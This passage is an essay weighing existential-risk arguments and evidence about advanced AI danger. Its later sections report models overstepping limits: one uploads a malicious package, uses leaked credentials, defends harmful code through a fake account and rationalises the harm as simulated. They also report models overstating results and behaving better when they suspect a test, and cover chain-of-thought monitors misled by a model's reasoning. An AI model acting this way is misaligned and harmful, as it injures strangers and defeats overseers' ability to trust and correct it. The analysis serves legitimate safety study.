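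Suppose the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, including this one, and the risk afterward is $r_s$ per century. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction $f$ is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-r_s}{r_s}.$$

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most $fv$. The rest is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the danger ends with this century, the formula simplifies to $fv \times r/r_s$.

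The table gives the value of the cut in multiples of $fv$, assuming a risk of one in six per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17 | 167 | 1,670 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 320 |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 | 6 | 53 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

If the risk drops to one in 10,000 after this century, halving this century's risk is worth more than 800 centuries instead of half a century. Lowering it by one percentage point is worth about 100 centuries. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period, and the value of halving this century's risk is close to $fv$ again.

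Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger for a weekend and will have a long life if they survive, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive. The other is in danger for a year, so they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

High estimates of present risk therefore weaken the case for reducing it unless the dangerous period is short. If that period lasts ten centuries, a given proportional cut is most valuable when the risk is about 10% per century. The cut is then worth about $390fv$, compared with only about $11fv$ at 50% per century. If the danger ends this century, a higher present risk instead makes the cut more valuable.

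This is a problem for people who think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, since future technology will presumably be more powerful still. They need a reason to expect the danger to pass soon, though they don't have to be sure that it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six forever. The cut is then worth about $168fv$ on average.

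In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall makes a similar point about discount rates. At the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true risk is at most a tenth of that. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at 18% or more, because almost all of that chance comes from the lower estimate.

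Survival would be evidence that the risk was low. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post about his paper, compared humanity to a sports team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than they thought. Similarly, a civilization that lasted eighty centuries probably didn't face a one-in-six risk in each one.

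However, another commenter on the post pointed out that the worlds where humanity has a long future may also be the worlds where this century is already fairly safe, which leaves less risk for safety work to reduce. Suppose that in the 10% case above, this century's risk is only 1%. The average value of the cut then falls from $168fv$ to about $11fv$. A small chance of lasting safety supports large stakes only if humanity could plausibly be in serious danger now and still become very safe later.

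### Reasons to expect safety later

The oldest proposal for ending the danger is to settle space. If humanity lived on many planets, no asteroid or volcano could destroy it. Thorstad replies that natural hazards are a tiny part of the problem, since Ord puts the risk from them at about one in 10,000 this century. People worry much more about engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Light-years of distance might protect a civilization spread across many stars, but settling them is millennia away.

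Suppose there are ten settlements, each with an independent one-in-six risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in 60 million. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of something that would destroy them all together, the total risk is at least 1% per century, and the stakes are at most those in the first column of the table.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, expects some groups to leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and cut off communication, which would protect them from hostile software and dangerous ideas. Only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. One reader answered that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that colonies on barren worlds would be easier to destroy than Earth. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel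 Deudney, author of *Dark Skies*, considers space settlement itself an existential threat in the same category as nuclear war. Space settlement therefore seems a weak reason to expect safety within a century or two.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, including by becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad questions how much this could help. Some governments already represent at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect and that much more reason to reduce global risks. Cutting risk from one in six to one in 10,000 would be a much larger change, by a factor of about 1,670. Thorstad also thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

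Thorstad's calculation about unity seems too pessimistic, because it includes only a government's motive to reduce risk. Uniting rival states would also remove their reason to build many of the most dangerous weapons. Still, nobody has explained in detail how humanity would become so much wiser. Thorstad's doubts about the Kuznets curve, the idea that richer societies spend more on safety, leave that route to lower risk uncertain too.

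Better defenses might reduce the risk enough even without greater wisdom. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects cheap detection and sterilization to stop pandemics, and local production to help economies recover from disasters. He thinks the yearly risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, adds that a technologically mature civilization would have no inventions left to surprise it. In terms of Bostrom's urn, it would have drawn all the balls and could build defenses against every known danger. A persistent 10% risk would then require a threat that nobody could defend against, or one whose defense nobody would pay for. He guesses there is about a 20% chance that such a threat exists. This is a good reply to the claim that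 more powerful technology must bring more risk. But it does not show that maturity is near, or that the defenses would reduce the risk to one in 10,000 per century rather than, say, one in 100.

### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

An aligned superintelligence could bring maturity much sooner, since it might invent the defenses, block hostile AI systems and help states enforce their agreements. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. One reader of Harris's summary objected that it is the main reason people believe in the time of perils. The objection is fair, because although Thorstad shows that enormous stakes depend on the period of danger being short, he cannot conclude that it will be long without examining the most popular reason to think it will be short.

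If superintelligence arrives this century and ends the danger, $N$ is 1 and the top row of the table applies. Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that a benign superintelligence, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival, though he calls this a subjective judgment.

Thorstad doubts that AI will keep improving itself fast enough, for long enough, to produce a sudden leap to superintelligence. In a comment on his work, he compares a spurt of self-improvement to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break with the past. However, AI that improved gradually could also provide defenses. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive has less reason to fear it, but also less reason to expect the other dangers to end soon.

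Alignment might not be enough. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, and not only the chance that a system escapes control. An AI that obeyed its users would still be dangerous if some of them wanted to create a plague. The risk from AI could also recur, since each new generation of systems might have to be aligned.

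Ending the danger may therefore require a lasting settlement of who holds power, so that nobody can use superintelligence to destroy everyone else. Shulman suggests that AI police could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to end up in some stable arrangement because an unstable one would keep changing until it became stable.

A stable arrangement can be a bad one, like the authoritarian world government in the earlier example. If each safe century under such a government were worth a tenth as much as a century today, the multiple of 1,670 would fall to about 167. The stakes also depend on how power is distributed in the long run, and people who hurry to end the risk of extinction could leave it badly distributed.

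### Predicting effects on the far future

Even if the stakes are enormous, people may be unable to tell which actions help. The philosopher Hilary Greaves analyzed this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). For example, helping someone across a road slightly changes when people meet and have children, so it eventually changes who exists. These distant effects could be very good or very bad, but there is no more reason to expect one than the other, so Greaves thinks people can ignore them.

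She is more troubled by cases with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects population growth, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. AI safety raises the same difficulty, since both safety research and a halt to AI development could backfire.

Greaves does not conclude that people should ignore the distant future, and she and MacAskill later argued that it should be a high priority. Beckstead's point that preventing extinction requires little prediction of the distant future reduces the problem, but it does not help when experts disagree about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

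The effects of an action might also fade. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programs would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a tiny amount $p$. The benefit would last until some later event made the work irrelevant. For instance, another catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species might have evolved to replace it.

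If such events happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that the effect lasts another $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys $w$ years of healthy life each year, the work is worth about

$$\frac{p\,w}{\lambda}.$$

Tarsney chooses figures that are unfavorable to safety work. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on safety for a thousand years, its chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so $p$ is $2 \times 10^{-14}$. With $w$ at six billion, safety work beats public health only if $\lambda$ is below about one in 83 million per year.

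If people begin spreading through the galaxy in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to about one in 7,400 per year. Thorstad's pessimistic case, a constant risk of one in six per century, is still too high, at more than thirteen times that threshold. But the result is sensitive to $p$. If a million dollars reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable, safety work is the better choice even in the pessimistic case without space settlement.

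Uncertainty about these figures favors safety work. Tarsney considers someone who assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and one in a thousand to $\lambda$ being at most one in a million. For that person, the expected value of safety work is at least 47 times that of public health, even with the unfavorable $p$. Nearly all of that expected value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and even in that scenario the money has only a minuscule chance of making a difference. Philosophers call such reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs "fanaticism".

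*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's estimate that $10^{52}$ happy people could exist, and concludes that the expected number is $10^{48}$. The arithmetic is correct, but the same method could use an even smaller probability to justify almost anything, if the number attached to it were large enough. Tarsney thinks the case for prioritizing the far future survives the problem of fading effects, but he leaves a doubt about fanaticism. Someone who thinks $p$ is closer to one in ten million and space settlement is likely needs to rely much less on remote possibilities.

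His model assumes that the money makes survival more likely, so it does not address Greaves's worry. But it does give a reason to work on preventing extinction rather than on reforming institutions or values, because the effects of a reform are more likely to fade.

### People who may never exist

The objections so far assume the impersonal view. Many people reject it and think that creating a happy person is morally neutral, although creating a miserable one is bad. If they are right, failing to create $10^{38}$ happy lives is not a loss.

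In *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale explains two arguments that MacAskill gives against this intuition in *What We Owe the Future*. One is that any large policy changes who will be born. For example, a plan to limit climate change would not make the future better for the people who would otherwise have lived in it, because different people would exist instead. If only benefits to particular people counted, it would be hard to explain why the plan was good.

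The other argument concerns a woman with a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines, but if she waits and takes supplements, she will have a different child who does not. Waiting is clearly better, but the neutral view implies that the two choices are equally good, because it holds that having either child is as good as having none.

Wolfendale is suspicious of both arguments, and the neutral view has a reasonable defense. Its supporters can say that having a child is neither better nor worse than having none, without saying that it is exactly as good. Two careers can be similarly hard to compare, and a small raise in one need not make it better. Supporters can also hold that people who are going to have a child should have the one who will be better off. This explains the migraine case without implying that a larger population is better.

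The impersonal view also has troubling implications. If total well-being is what matters, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. MacAskill accepts this, but many philosophers consider it a reason to reject the view.

The far future still matters on the neutral view, because that view counts the misery of future people. Preventing a permanent tyranny could matter enormously, even if ensuring that happy people exist did not. Someone unsure whether to accept the neutral view or the impersonal one might also give the impersonal view some weight. But if they multiply its huge stakes by their confidence in it, it will dominate their decision even when that confidence is very low, which is another form of fanaticism.

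### What is at stake for people alive today

None of these objections applies to the harm a catastrophe would do to people already alive. If it would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who now die each year. Thorstad himself allows that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile for the sake of present people alone.

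This argument doesn't require a time of perils or any prediction about distant centuries. Higher estimates of risk also strengthen it, as one would expect, because a danger more likely to kill people alive today deserves more attention. But the argument depends on how much people can reduce the risk. With Tarsney's unfavorable $p$, a million dollars would save almost nobody alive today. If $p$ were one in ten million, the same money would save about 800 people in expectation, compared with about 333 for the best public health program he considers.

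The argument supports precautions against any disaster that could kill billions, but it gives little extra weight to disasters that would leave no survivors. It gives little support to work whose benefits would come only after everyone now alive had died. Bostrom showed with his timing models that the argument also cannot justify a very long delay to a superintelligence that would greatly extend people's lives.

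## How dangerous the arrival of advanced AI is, and whether more time makes it safer

Whether delay makes humanity safer depends mainly on the chance of an existential catastrophe if superintelligence arrived soon and on how quickly safety work lowers that chance. Multiplying the two gives roughly the risk that a year of work removes. The table shows the result for a high and a low value of each.

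| Chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrived now | A year of work removes a tenth of it | A year of work removes a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 percentage points | 0.5 points |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |

If other dangers add 0.1 points a year, as in the earlier examples, waiting a year lowers total risk in every case except the last. Someone who counts only people alive today would need a larger benefit to justify waiting, because many of those people would die in the meantime.

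Nobody can directly measure how dangerous the arrival of advanced AI is, or whether more time makes it safer. Engineers can estimate how often a new aircraft will crash by testing its parts and flying prototypes, but no one has built a superintelligence, and the first failure might leave no chance to try again. Tests on weaker AI are the nearest substitute, but the danger may come from abilities that weaker AI lacks.

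The rate of improvement is even harder to measure, because it is the change in a quantity that nobody can observe. The models also change while people are studying them. If next year's model misbehaves less in tests, it may be better aligned, or it may just be better at recognizing when it is being tested. A model that does more damage may be more capable rather than worse aligned.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are also becoming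 harder to measure.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

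| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Perhaps the mention of losing control brought a particular story to mind. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys may come from wording alone. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

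These answers differ from the quantity in the table above because they include the chance that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever exist must think superintelligence would carry a 10% risk if it were built. The respondents also gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so many were probably imagining decades of preparation. They might have given a higher number for a superintelligence that arrived in 2028.

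Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 of them and 80 experts on various risks. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Their error about the pace of AI weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower figure because of their records, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about the dangers.

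In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical to find out why people disagree. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. But for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come, and the skeptics expected humanity to have a great deal of time before it did.

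People who work on the problem full-time often give much higher estimates. MIRI's research leaders say over 90% without aggressive government action, and the AI Futures Project has said 75% for development at full speed. People who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of studying it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But that career also gives them more knowledge of the subject. Averaging these estimates would make little sense, because they are answers to different questions. They do show that informed people disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, and that nobody has evidence strong enough to persuade the others.

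### What current models have done

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each one, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to the instructions, the network had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

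In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before acting, it repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated.

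Anthropic first took those statements at face value. Its researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, each time editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that real people might be harmed, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer output, without the story leading up to it, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

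Other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had left internet access on and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that across 122 runs of seven models, testers found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project.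 When another developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model used a fake account to defend it, called the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to put the code back. AISI found no actual harm.

AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The model already had the relevant moral knowledge, so teaching it more facts about right and wrong would probably not have helped.

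### What the incidents imply about stronger systems

The incidents support a limited version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training gives AI systems unintended aims. Anthropic unintentionally trained a model that would attack strangers to finish an exercise. But their case for expecting extinction also requires AI systems to have goals that conflict with human survival. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies of the model, and no attempt to hide evidence from its overseers. The model in AISI's incident deceived outsiders, but it did so to complete its assigned exercise.

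A stronger system with the same recklessness could do much more damage, and it might not need any hidden goal. It is hard to infer from the record how often this would happen. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. However, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's tests. Nearly all of the 481 million transcripts came from situations that gave a model no reason or no chance to attack anyone, so the average rate of misbehavior could be very low even if the rate were high in the rare situations that matter.

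Earlier models had shown milder forms of both failings, but Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would go as far as it did in these incidents. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that watch actions as they happen and can block them caught the behavior reliably.

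METR has examined the broader question of whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's rating of the danger from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

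That reason matters a great deal for any forecast about superintelligence, because a risk kept low by models' limited abilities will not stay low as they improve. The risk is roughly the product of three probabilities: that a model tries to do something catastrophic, that it is able to, and that safeguards fail to stop it. If these are, to use invented numbers, 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a later model is just as well aligned and guarded but has a 50% chance of being able to do it, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher.

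The review was fairly lightweight, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. In June, METR had studied a more specific danger, a group of AI agents running inside a company without its permission. METR (2026) judged that agents at that time could not hide such an operation on a significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier operations to become substantially more plausible within months. Rosenberg's skeptics and worriers had already picked out a similar question as important. They asked whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

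Models' current good behavior may not continue once people can no longer check most of what they do. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). In his view, the hard part begins when a system is so much more capable than its overseers that they can no longer tell good work from bad, and nobody has had to deal with that yet. If he is right, successes with today's models and many of their failures are weak evidence about superintelligence.

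### How far alignment training carries over

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Taken at face value, that removes more than 60% of the problem in a few months, far faster than the 10% a year in many of Bostrom's examples.

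The drop doesn't measure how quickly the risk from superintelligence is falling. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so almost any successor would have looked better. The test also covers a failure that Anthropic already knew about. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic suggests that newer models attack less partly because of better alignment training, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. The newer models did mention more often that they were being tested. If a model attacked half the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would attack in only 10% of test runs if it recognized four in five tests, but it would be no safer outside tests.

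The two sets of results suggest that suspicion of a test can make a model look either worse or better than it would in real use. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may reason about an attack without raising any objection, whereas one that treats them as a test may hold back.

Better evidence comes from training in one kind of situation and testing in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though the training had been about other people's choices. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

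Kutasov and colleagues also tried the shortcut of training on cases that resembled the test. Scores on the test improved, but separate audits found no improvement. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked. Cotra worries about this kind of mistake, and the experiment shows that researchers can sometimes catch it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that generalize, on older models and particular tests, while Lindsey describes how such efforts usually turn out. Together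 they suggest that safety work makes progress but its results are uneven, and nobody knows whether the successful methods would still work on systems much more capable than those tested.

### How fast capabilities are improving

Progress in alignment has to be compared with the time available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

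Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

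The forecast deserves attention but not too much trust. Its main support is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and METR's figure also comes from a single company. A group that moves its dates this far in one update could move them back. Still, anyone who gives the forecast even modest weight should plan for the possibility that researchers have two years, rather than twenty, before the decisive systems exist. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, twenty years would cut a 50% risk to about 6%, but two years would cut it only to about 40%.

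### Whether AI will speed up safety research as well

Faster AI progress need not leave less time for safety in the sense that matters, because AI might also do safety research. Let $c$ be the factor by which AI speeds up work on capabilities and $s$ the factor for safety work. If superintelligence would have arrived in $T$ years at the old pace, it now arrives in $T/c$ years, and researchers get the equivalent of

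$$\frac{s}{c}\,T$$

years of safety work before then. Only the ratio matters. With a starting risk of 50%, a six-year wait at the old pace and safety work that removes 10% of the risk per year, the risk at arrival is about 27%. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, it is still 27%. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the risk is about 36%, and if it makes capabilities research four times as fast without helping safety, it is about 43%.

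There is some reason to expect safety research to fall behind capabilities research. AI improves fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can train a model by rewarding it for right answers. Much capabilities research can be checked this way, since a computer can measure whether a change to the training method lowers the error rate. Some safety research can be too, such as building better monitors for known kinds of misbehavior. But nobody has verified answers to the question of whether a new system would betray its makers once it had the power, so developers can't train a model to answer it in the same way.

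AI has not mastered open-ended research, even when the results can be scored. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

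The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This did little damage in Epoch AI's test, because people could measure the real gain. In safety research, an overconfident report might be the only evidence that a system is safe. An AI that has learned to produce work that looks good would be particularly dangerous doing this research, even if it intended no harm.

METR (2026) found similar weaknesses when it evaluated Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the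 catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

AI's weakness at open-ended work slows capabilities research as well as safety research, which is some reason to expect more time than the shortest forecasts suggest. In the unfavorable case, AI becomes good enough at checkable work to build much stronger systems but remains unreliable at judging whether they are safe. METR's estimate of doubled progress, which applies to well-specified tasks, fits that case. But no one has published a comparable estimate for alignment research, so $s$ is close to a guess.

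### One moment of danger, or many

Most of the calculations so far treat the arrival of superintelligence as a single event. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

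If they are right, AI would gain power over the world in many small steps, and there may be no single day when it arrives. A hospital, a bank or an army has to decide what to let an AI do, retrain its staff, work out who is liable for mistakes and fix what goes wrong. People could learn from one step before taking the next.

Learning from experience can reduce the risk substantially. If a 20% risk of catastrophe is spread over ten equal steps and people learn nothing along the way, the total is still 20%. If surviving each step teaches them enough to cut the risk of the next one by a fifth, the total falls to about 9%. More time would then help mainly by letting people gain experience with AI in use, and a halt that prevented them from using it would lose some of that benefit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accordingly favor institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected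 defense against AI risks.

Their argument is most convincing about AI's effects on jobs, medicine and government, where somebody has to choose to adopt it. It is less convincing about dangers to people who haven't adopted it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked a developer's project although neither the developer nor PyPI had adopted the model. AI companies are also quick to use their own models for research, which is where a sudden jump in capabilities would begin, so institutions may resist adoption least there.

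Slow institutions could even make things worse if an attacker adopted AI faster than defenders did. People can learn from small failures how to avoid large ones only if the two are similar. Anthropic learned a good deal about reckless models from the 2026 incidents, but those incidents might be much less informative about a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need to. The gradual picture therefore makes one decisive moment less likely but still possible, and someone who finds both pictures plausible would want to prepare for each.

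### Working early or working on the systems themselves

If there is a decisive system, safety researchers can work before it exists or wait until they can study it. Bostrom expects work on the actual system to be much more productive. Earlier research that removed a steady 10% of the risk a year would take more than six years to reduce the risk as much as the first 1.3 years of the pause in his phased model.

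Events in 2026 give his view some support. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It added such tests only after a model failed in a real situation. Researchers who spent another year thinking about hypothetical models might never have thought to run them.

Early work had still helped. Anthropic already knew about biased reasoning and recklessness from weaker models, so it had predicted the type of failure but not how serious it would be. Researchers also have to develop methods for investigating the incidents, such as rerunning a model with altered evidence, before an emergency. They would get much more done in a year-long pause if they started with good tools than if they had to invent them first.

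While researchers study a system before launch, it might escape or somebody might steal it, a risk that Bostrom's phased model largely leaves out. Suppose launching the system immediately would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, and 1.3 years of study would lower this to about 16%. The study would be well worth it if holding the system for that long added a 1% risk of catastrophe, but would gain nothing if it added 17%. This added risk depends on the company's security and monitoring, which is one more reason to work on those early.

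Researchers could compare the two kinds of work directly, at least for ordinary models. One team would settle on its alignment methods using only older models, while a second team with the same budget developed methods with access to the new one. A third group would then test both sets of methods in situations neither team had seen. If the first team did nearly as well over several generations of models, early work would deserve more of the credit, and there would be some reason to expect its results to carry over to stronger systems. If the first team's methods kept failing at each new generation, most of the useful time would come after a system exists.

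Researchers could also gather evidence by predicting, before they train a model, how often it will misbehave in particular situations. They could then compare these predictions with its behavior in real use, which looks less like a test. Accurate predictions would show that researchers understand how alignment changes as models grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. If such changes are common, even a long record of success with weaker models would provide little evidence about the next one.

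## What the argument implies for AI safety research and governance

Spending more on AI safety now is justified only if the risk is large enough to matter, extra work would reduce it, present efforts fall short, and waiting would do some harm. Even a high chance of catastrophe meets only the first condition, since extra work might be ineffective, redundant, or better done in ten years' time.

The size of the risk is the least troublesome of these conditions. With eight billion people alive, even the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 means an expected 30 million deaths, about half as many as die from all causes in a year. Someone who accepts that estimate should still want cheap, effective safety work if it exists and nobody else will pay for it.

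### Why markets and governments do too little

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. Markets supply too little of such goods because each person can leave others to pay. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) argues that a lower risk of existential catastrophe is a global public good.

A company that makes its AI less likely to kill everyone protects eight billion people but can't charge most of them for it. Suppose a company worth \$1 trillion takes a 1% risk of human extinction. Its shareholders' expected financial loss is \$10 billion, while the expected loss of life in the US alone is 3.3 million people. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is about \$7 million. At that value, the American loss is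 \$23 trillion, more than 2,000 times the shareholders' financial loss.

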